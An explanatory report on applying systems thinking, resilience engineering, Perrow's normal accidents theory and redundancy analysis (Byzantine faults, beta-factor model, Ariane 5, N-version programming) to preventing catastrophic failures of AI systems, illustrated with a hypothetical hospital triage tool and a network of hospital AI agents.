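# Systems thinking and resilience engineering for preventing catastrophic AI failures

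## What robustness, resilience and system failure mean

In safety engineering, systems thinking means explaining and preventing accidents by studying a whole system instead of one broken part at a time. Engineers call this whole a socio-technical system, which includes machines, the people who run them, the procedures those people follow and the organisations that employ them. Resilience engineering is a younger field that studies how such systems cope with events nobody planned for. Both fields developed around aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations have begun to give AI systems work in which a mistake can spread far before anyone notices.

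People usually respond to a dangerous technology by adding safeguards, such as a backup, a monitor or a human reviewer. These help only if they keep working when the system they guard goes wrong, and a good part of safety engineering is finding out whether safeguards that look separate would fail for the same reason. This work needs defined terms, because engineers use "failure", "safety" and "resilience" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and do not always agree on what they mean.

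Suppose a hypothetical hospital's emergency department relies on an AI triage tool, which uses each arriving patient's symptoms, vital signs and records to assign a place in the queue. A nurse can overrule the tool but rarely does on a busy night.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard definitions come from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or supposed cause of the error.

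Suppose the programmers of the triage tool assumed that every thermometer reports in Celsius. That assumption is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. Then the hospital buys thermometers set to Fahrenheit. When a feverish man's temperature reads 104, the tool rejects the reading as impossible and fills in a normal temperature. The wrong value in memory is an error that no user has seen yet. If the man's other signs put him near the front of the queue anyway, the error has no consequence. If they do not, the tool ranks him, a patient with sepsis, behind someone with a sprained ankle, and a failure occurs when the nurse receives that wrong rank.

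This is a failure of the tool but not yet of the hospital. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a component has failed when it delivers wrong service, but the error is still internal to the larger system. A nurse who looks at the man and moves him up the queue keeps the error from becoming a failure of the hospital. Fault tolerance means delivering correct service even though some components are faulty, and it depends on such interventions, by people or machines.

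Whether the nurse can intervene depends heavily on how the tool fails. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures in which the service halts from those in which it continues with wrong content, and failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. Staff who see a blank screen go back to paper forms within minutes, but they have no reason to intervene if the tool shows a plausible but wrong rank without a warning.

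They also judge correct service against the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, rather than its written specification. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still be a failure, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only by their consequences. This is a minor worry for a thermometer, but it matters a great deal for AI. A faulty specification is close to normal for a triage tool, because nobody can write down in full what "rank patients by urgency" requires, and the hospital will probably have settled for a good score on a set of past cases.

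### Hazards, losses and why reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety concerns harm, and the two come apart more often than one might expect.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, where the people with a stake in the system decide which losses count. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss (Leveson, 2020, *Safety III*). For the hospital, a death or a lasting injury is a loss, and a patient in urgent need waiting unobserved is a hazard. Whether this hazard leads to a loss depends on conditions such as the length of the queue and how fast the illness progresses. Leveson ranks designing the hazard out as the best remedy. If that isn't possible, engineers try to make the hazard rarer, then to stop it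 from causing an accident, and only as a last resort to limit the damage.

A system can cause harm even when every component works as specified, as happened in a chemical accident in England. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a reactor in which a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. One day a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and held its settings. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

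The triage tool could produce the same kind of accident. Suppose the tool is specified to rank patients on arrival, and it does this flawlessly. A woman with slow internal bleeding arrives with normal blood pressure and receives a low rank. She keeps that rank for four hours while her condition worsens, because nobody asked for a second ranking. Leveson would call this an accident without a component failure, while Avižienis and colleagues would call it a failure that reveals a specification fault. On either account, the hospital learns little about its safety by checking that the tool met its specification.

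A tool can also be unreliable but fairly safe, for example if it crashes every week but the department's nurses take over smoothly by hand. Leveson adds that measures to improve reliability can reduce safety. For instance, a tank that can bear far more than its working pressure often brings new dangers of explosion if it ruptures. Reliable software may create a similar problem, because if the triage tool goes down only once in five years, few of the nurses on duty will have practised working without it.

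Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or so much greater that the two cannot be compared. A single death in the waiting room might meet that definition. This report uses the word more narrowly, for institutional or societal harm that is very large, spreads from one organisation to others, or cannot be repaired. The hospital's thermometer problem would come closer to this if the vendor had installed the same faulty software in three hundred hospitals. An overloaded department normally diverts patients to its neighbours, but that helps little if the neighbours are ranking their own patients wrongly for the same reason. When several systems fail because of a single shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

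### Robustness and the four meanings of resilience

People who ask for a "resilient" hospital may mean different things. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, sorted the technical uses of the word into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015).

The most familiar meaning of resilience is rebound, the return to normal after a shock. For example, the triage tool goes down at two in the morning and comes back at five, and the queue is back to its usual length by noon. Rebound is easy to measure in hours, but the recovery time reveals little about what made the recovery possible. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) stresses that the capacity to adapt exists before a disruption requires it, and cites space shuttle mission controllers, who built up their skill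 at handling anomalies over time.

Others use resilience as a synonym for robustness. A robust system keeps working under disturbances its designers anticipated. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods describes this as the ability to withstand known risks, if necessary in a reduced mode. The hospital becomes more robust when it buys a second server, tests the tool on incomplete records, and sets it up to rank patients by vital signs alone when the records system is down. That last measure is an example of graceful degradation, in which a system drops its least essential functions first instead of failing completely.

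Graceful extensibility, the meaning Woods puts at the centre of resilience engineering, is the opposite of brittleness. It concerns how a system behaves when a surprise pushes it to the limit of what it can handle, or past it. For example, a leak at a nearby factory might send eighty people to the hospital with a poisoning absent from the tool's training data, and the tool might rank nearly all of them as minor cases. A brittle department keeps those ranks until somebody collapses. In an extensible one, a senior nurse spots the pattern early, has the authority to set the tool aside, brings in staff from other wards and improvises a way to sort the patients. The plan for a tool outage included none of these steps, and the tool was still running. Woods later developed the idea into a general theory.

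Sustained adaptability, as Woods uses the term, describes network architectures that can keep adapting to future surprises as conditions change over years. Over a decade, the hospital may replace its triage model several times, while the nurses who remember sorting patients by hand retire and the population it serves grows older. Even if it coped well with the factory leak, it may be losing the ability to cope with the next surprise.

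These qualities can conflict. *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Naval Postgraduate School's Energy Academic Group, gives the example of power lines: composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make it harder to rebound. A triage tool closely integrated with the hospital's records and bed management might likewise withstand more small disturbances than a simple tool but take longer to restore after a large one.

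Robustness is also easier to test than the wider kind of resilience, because an engineer can list known disturbances and try them but can't list unanticipated ones. Evidence for the wider kind of resilience is therefore mostly indirect: spare staff, unscripted drills, clear authority to depart from procedure, and a record of how people handled past surprises. A hospital manager or regulator could reasonably find this less satisfying than a test result.

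### Three traditions and what each one studies

Reliability engineering took shape after the Second World War as military electronics multiplied, and the high failure rate of early space missions made it more important. It studies individual components and how often they fail. Reliability engineers work from the bottom up, asking what happens to the system if a part stops working, and they respond with spares, safety margins, parallel units and scheduled replacement. In the hospital, they would count server outages and estimate how often the model misses a critical case. The method has the advantage of producing numbers, but Leveson warns against treating them as a measure of risk, since they cover random failures and leave out accidents like the one at the reactor.

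System safety came out of the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s. Leveson recounts that four of 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, the designers had sized the silo elevator's counterweights only for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface. After an exercise, the crew had to lower the missile with its fuel still on board, and the drive mechanism held it only until the last five feet. Many such problems arose at the interfaces between parts, which no single designer was examining. The Air Force issued its first specification for system safety in 1962. Analysts using this approach study the whole system, including its operators and managers. They work from the top down, identifying the losses, then the hazards, then the combinations of correct and incorrect behaviour that could produce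 them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson revised the approach for systems that depend on software, and her hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), builds on it.

Resilience engineering is much more recent. Woods and others began to develop it between 2000 and 2003, partly in response to several accidents at NASA. Fourteen researchers met for its first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Researchers in the field study how systems gain or lose adaptive capacity, which is the readiness of people and organisations to change how they work when conditions change. They therefore pay as much attention to ordinary days as to accidents. In the hospital, they would want to know how nurses actually use the tool at three in the morning and which of their workarounds keep patients safe.

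The last two traditions share people as well as ideas. Leveson, Woods and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel produced one of the field's first books in 2006. Hollnagel later contrasted "Safety-I", in which as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", in which as many things as possible go right. But Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man, saying that in forty years she never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything. She calls Safety-II a giant step backward, objecting that "goes right" has no definition and that a run of good outcomes does not prove a hazard is gone.

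That second objection is hard to answer. The hospital would have learned nothing about Fahrenheit thermometers from studying a thousand quiet nights. But resilience engineers can fairly reply that an inquiry that examines only the bad night will find a nurse who accepted the tool's ranking without checking it, and may blame her, without learning that every nurse does the same on every shift and usually has no time to check. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Leveson wants flexible and adaptable systems too, but she insists that designers build those properties into the whole system rather than leave them to the operators.

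### What "AI resilience" refers to

The AI industry has also adopted the term "resilience", and its meaning is unclear there too. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, an article for the trade publication IT Pro, Woollaston (2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% within a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". More than 50 experts gave her their views. They did not entirely agree on what the term means, and most defined it in terms of their own discipline. For backup teams, it means restoring a system after an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps) has corrupted or deleted something. For security teams, it means treating each agent as a new kind of identity. For people in governance, it involves proof for regulators. A company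 could therefore satisfy one of these groups without addressing the others' concerns.

Research papers also differ in how they use these terms. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) assign reliability to the period before deployment, when developers try to prevent failures, and resilience to the period after it, when operators must recover from them. This division is workable and lets them apply established measures, such as mean time between failures, to status data from AI services. But resilience in this sense is mostly what Woods calls rebound. Status data also show outages better than they show bad answers from a running service, and bad answers are what would hurt patients in the triage queue.

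This report uses resilience in its broader sense, meaning the ability to keep or regain essential functions under disturbances, including ones nobody anticipated. This covers adjustment beforehand as well as recovery. The working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* likewise includes changes that a system makes before, during or after a disturbance. "AI resilience" accordingly describes the socio-technical system that depends on AI, not the model alone. A hospital can be resilient with a mediocre triage tool if its staff notice bad rankings and have the time and authority to correct them. It can still be fragile with an excellent tool if, for instance, a nurse who doubts a ranking checks it with an assistant that runs on the same model.

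## Accidents that arise from interactions between parts

In the English reactor accident, the computer did exactly what its programmers intended. The best-known theory of accidents that arise from interactions between parts comes from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, studied the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and concluded that certain technologies will have serious accidents from time to time however hard people try to prevent them.

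### Three Mile Island

A reactor of this type has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the primary circuit at a steady pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fault stopped the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. But a reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, and the steam generators needed water to carry that heat away. The plant had a backup water supply. The NRC reported eight days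 later, in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), that closed valves had cut off both backup lines.

Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and the relief valve opened. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. The control panel indicated that the valve had shut, because the indicator light responded to the command sent to the valve and not to the valve's actual position.

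The operators had no direct way to discover the mistake. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so it had no water-level gauge, and they judged the level over the core from the level in the pressuriser. As the pressure dropped, water in the circuit began to boil, and pockets of steam kept the pressuriser's level high while the vessel lost water.

The operators therefore saw a pressuriser about to overfill. Emergency pumps were forcing water into the circuit, and they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because a full one can no longer cushion changes in pressure. They cut the flow and also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The circuit was in fact draining, and the core overheated. Cutting the flow would have made sense if the circuit had held too much water.

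More than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Charles Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Many people blamed the operators for cutting the flow, but Perrow points out that they were following their training. He counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. He argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. An engineer who checked them one at a time would have found little to worry about.

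### Complexity, coupling and the chart

Perrow explains such accidents with two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Interactive complexity is high when one part serves several functions, when outputs feed back into earlier steps, or when operators must infer the system's state from indirect signs, as they did with the pressuriser. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow calls systems like the assembly line linear.

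The second property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be paused, the steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system gives people time to stop and find another way. This chart combines the two properties, with one example in each of its four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
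| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Trade school | University |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. In a university, many things interact unexpectedly, but a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both problems, because its operators may not understand what is happening and have little time to find out.

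Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so engineers add safeguards. Sooner or later, two or more small failures will combine in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat those safeguards. Testing cannot rule this out because there are too many combinations to check. A plant with a hundred parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failed parts, which a patient team might examine, but nearly four million possible sets of four. Tight coupling then lets the failures spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, even though it may be very rare.

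On this view, safeguards do not solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

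Perrow also doubts that an organisation can have both the central control that tight coupling requires and the local control that complexity requires. Control needs to be central because responses must be fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but it also needs to be local because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. For systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident, he advises abandoning them, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled, even if that makes them less efficient.

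### Organisations with unexpectedly good records

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work with few catastrophes, including US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high reliability organisations, and argued that good management and training could keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe.

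The Berkeley group attributed the good record to several practices. Leaders ranked safety alongside performance, staff learned from near misses and simulations as well as from accidents, and people checked each other's work. For example, at least three people on a carrier control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. The carriers also seemed to have solved Perrow's dilemma. They had a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could abort a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two organisational researchers, later described a habit of attention that these organisations shared. Their people treat small anomalies as signs of a wider problem, distrust simple explanations, and, in a crisis, let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

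Dulac and colleagues accept that carriers have a strong safety culture, but they doubt that the lessons apply to harder cases. The sailor can stop a landing but not order one. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little disruption. Above all, La Porte and a colleague reported that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers at any time that allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. AI developers are closer to the shuttle's position, because they cannot fully explain how their own models produce an answer. They can copy the carriers' attention to near misses, but they lack the technical knowledge that helped the crews judge which anomalies mattered.

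### Sagan's test and the problem of proof

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test of Perrow's theory because few organisations have had stronger reasons to be careful. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, because group interests, production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan also stressed that people under uncertainty can consider only a few of the things that might go wrong.

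Perrow is not a neutral judge of a test that favoured his theory, and the evidence can be read another way. The United States got through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear detonation. A high reliability theorist could credit the weapons system's many checks, while the near misses Sagan describes suggest that luck played a part. We cannot tell from the record alone how much of the outcome was luck.

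A more basic difficulty is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Researchers who knew how air traffic control works have classified it in opposite ways. The Berkeley researchers regarded it as both complex and tightly coupled, so its good record counted against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues classify it as neither, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Under their classification, the same record supports Perrow.

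The theory is also hard to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs for decades without a serious accident, a defender can reply that such accidents are rare. If the plant has an accident and investigators find a serious mistake, Perrow does not count it as a system accident, since in the purest case nobody did anything seriously wrong. He excludes the Challenger shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak and Chernobyl on these grounds. Yet *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats Chernobyl as a leading example of harmful interaction, noting that investigators found no specific component failure. The worldwide computer breakdown feared at the start of 2000 raises a similar problem. Systems failed in many places, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

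Perrow points towards a fairer test of his theory. Investigators usually examine the plant that exploded and blame the conditions they find there, without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. A good study would score many plants for complexity and coupling before counting their accidents. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in the petroleum industry in 1999, and that their results supported him. But one industry is a narrow base for a claim about technology in general. Complexity and coupling help engineers find weak points in a design, but can't be used to predict how often it will fail.

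### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow gave up too soon. They agree with him that redundancy adds complexity, but think he was wrong to treat it as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit an interlock that physically prevents an unsafe step. They do not need to foresee every accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

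Like the English reactor accident, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander involved no component failure. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had been led to expect that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines down too early. Dulac and colleagues conclude from such cases that safety is a property of the whole system. For example, an inspector can judge a valve's reliability by examining the valve, but needs to know what it is connected to in order to judge whether the plant is safe.

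Kroll and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. Models that separate two kinds of cases are often scored by AUC, or "area under the curve". For the hospital's triage tool, AUC would be the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The tool could score 0.95 both in a hospital where patients wait ten minutes and in one where they wait four hours, although a wrong ranking is far more dangerous in the second.

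They make the same point about tests for bias, robustness and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They argue that good results are necessary but describe only a component. One of their examples is a model that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care, which treated past spending as a measure of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed this. Their aviation example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued that a subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the new aircraft and pilots did not know about the differences. After a series of fatal accidents, the fleet was grounded for more than a year.

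Much of the paper is about organisations. Kroll and colleagues describe companies that rush products out, hide bad news and give safety reviewers no power to stop a release. The paper offers site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a partial model for AI developers. Managers agree in advance how much disruption they will tolerate, and they delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Executives can still override the rule, but the process is designed to discourage this.

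These arguments rest on a selection of past disasters, so they are open to Perrow's criticism of investigators. Many companies rush their products and never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" in general, preferring to study harm from particular systems in use. Their reasoning does not require them to reject those questions, because a model's tendencies are also part of the system. Those tendencies matter more when the model chooses its own next action, as in an AI agent.

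### AI systems on the chart

Perrow's chart long predates today's AI chatbots and agents, but an engineer can check them for the same traits. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to explain a warning about two drugs. The model is complex, because nobody can fully trace how it reaches its answer. The arrangement around it is simple and loose, because the nurse can ask again or ring a pharmacist, and nothing happens to the patient until she acts. A wrong answer could still kill someone, but in Perrow's terms that would be a component failure, and an ordinary check could catch it.

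Suppose a hospital group uses several thousand AI agents to plan beds, prepare medicines and schedule staff, all reading and writing the same records. A forecasting agent marks a patient "discharge today" because it predicts that he will probably leave. A pharmacy agent sees the entry, packs the patient's medicines to take home and cancels his evening dose on the ward. The forecasting agent then treats the packed medicines as further evidence that he is leaving. A staffing agent counts the beds that will soon be empty and cancels two night nurses. Each agent has followed its instructions, but no doctor has decided to send anyone home.

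This system belongs in the same cell as the nuclear plant. The agents took the discharge entry for a fact when it recorded only an expectation, much as the operators misread the valve light. The agents' outputs feed back into their inputs, and a single shared record connects tasks that used to be separate. The coupling is tight because the agents act within seconds, so a mistake can spread through the hospital before the morning round.

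The number of agents matters less than how they are connected. A thousand agents that each answer one nurse's questions, with no shared records and no power to act, are about as loosely coupled as a thousand separate chatbots. To loosen the coupling in the discharge example, the hospital could hold any action that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a drug, until a staff member confirms it. It could also limit how many changes the agents make in an hour and keep enough trained people to do the work by hand. These measures give people more time to respond, but they do not make the system easier to understand. To reduce complexity, the designers could store forecasts and decisions in separate fields and have agents check the original order instead of another agent's summary. They could also prevent agents in one hospital from changing records in another, much as air traffic control divides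 the sky into sectors.

Adding another agent to monitor the rest is a harder choice. The monitor might notice the cancelled dose, but it also adds new connections and might delay an urgent drug because of the same misleading entry. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson in arguing that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Agents make this condition difficult to meet. An agent that finds one tool out of service may switch to another, which loosens the coupling but can create a connection that was not in the engineers' model.

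## Redundancy and the problem of shared failures

Redundancy means providing more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives if one fails. Perrow objected that redundant parts make a system more complicated. They can also fail together for the same reason, in which case they add cost but no safety.

### Spares and votes

The simplest kind of redundancy is a standby spare. The hospital in the earlier examples could run its triage tool on one server and keep a second ready to take over. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of failing on any given night, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one server's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. The chance that both fail on the same night is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

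That figure assumes a perfect switch. If the switching equipment misses one failure in twenty, the hospital loses its triage tool on about six nights in ten thousand, and on most of those nights the spare was working. A crash is easy to detect, but a server that keeps running and produces wrong rankings may not trigger the switch.

Majority voting copes with wrong answers as well as missing ones. Three units do the same calculation, and a device called a voter passes on whatever answer at least two of them give. Nobody has to work out which unit is faulty. If p is the probability that a unit fails, the probability that a particular pair fails while the third unit works is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three units fail together with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability

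3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.000298, or about three in ten thousand, so a single unit fails more than thirty times as often as the voting system. If each unit fails half the time, voting doesn't help, because the vote also fails half the time. If the units fail more often than that, the vote is less reliable than a single unit.

### Components that send conflicting information

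Three units are enough if each sends one answer to one voter. But a single voter can fail too, so some designers have the units compare answers with each other instead. Suppose three hospital servers each keep a copy of the queue and must agree on the next patient. A server with a faulty network card might send different names to the other two. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault.

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate by messenger and must either all attack or all retreat. One of them, the commander, sends an order to his lieutenants, but any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he gave.

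If one of three generals is a traitor, the lieutenants cannot be sure of both obeying a loyal commander and acting together when they are loyal. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 has no way to tell which. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending each a different order.

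Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision whatever he sent.

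In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs four members to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues found that the number is no lower if the generals only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of each other. If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, however, the generals can cope with any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can show the others exactly what the commander sent him.

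An engineer can use the 3f + 1 rule to calculate how many units are needed to tolerate a given number of faults, but not to estimate how many faults will occur at once. A hospital that buys four servers to tolerate one fault is assuming that two will not be faulty at the same time. If all four run software that wrongly assumes every thermometer reads in Celsius, all four are faulty and will agree on the wrong patient.

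### The beta-factor model

Engineers often account for shared causes with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the rest are independent.

If three units again have p = 0.01 and β is 0.1, each unit has a probability of 0.009 of failing by itself, and all three fail together with probability 0.001. Voting reduces the probability of system failure from separate faults to 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³, or about 0.00024, but it cannot protect against the shared failures. The total is about 0.00124, roughly four times the earlier result, and about four-fifths of it comes from the shared cause.

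| Arrangement | Probability of failure if all failures are independent | Probability of failure if a tenth have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority of three | 0.0003 | 0.00124 |
| Majority of five | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |

If failures are independent, adding two more units cuts the system's probability of failure by a factor of about thirty. If a tenth of failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the same two units help very little, because the probability of failure can't fall below 0.001 however many units vote. Halving β would improve reliability more than adding the two units.

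The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable two units but not the third. The value of β is also hard to estimate because joint failures of reliable equipment are rare. The model is most useful as a warning against multiplying small probabilities without asking what the units have in common.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movements. One was active and the other was a "hot" spare, running and ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the rocket's first flight, both stopped at almost the same time. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

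*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, traces the failure to a single calculation. The software, reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal motion into a format with a smaller range. Engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion might fail, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but there is no evidence that they checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. On that trajectory, the unprotected horizontal motion value became too large to convert.

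The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare can take over. But the spare was running the same program on the same flight, and it shut down for the same reason. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures, and noted that the computers had switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". In the beta-factor model, β was one for this kind of software fault.

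The calculation wasn't needed in flight. It belonged to a function that let launch crews restart the countdown of earlier Ariane rockets quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the function, apparently because they did not want to change software that worked.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem. The engineers ran many simulations of the whole flight, but they replaced both inertial units with software stand-ins. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. The second unit was no help because it had the same fault, but a rough estimate of the rocket's orientation might have been enough to keep it flying.

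### Separately written programs

Engineers can try to avoid the shared failures of identical software by writing the software more than once. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The finished programs run side by side, and the system chooses between their outputs by vote.

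Engineers soon used a two-program form of the idea in critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Sweden, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These arrangements are safe unless both programs make the same mistake, in which case their outputs agree and the safeguard is not triggered.

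John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, tested this assumption. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes how 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to determine from a set of radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain reflections would fit inside a circle of a given size.

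Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because using the same cases would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million more cases and checked the results against a thoroughly checked reference program's. They estimated that the million cases represented about twenty years of use.

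Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. Knight and Leveson estimated how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. They multiplied the programs' success rates to get the probability that none fails on a given case, added the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracted the sum from one to get the probability that two or more fail together. Over a million cases, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

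Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Even the student with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

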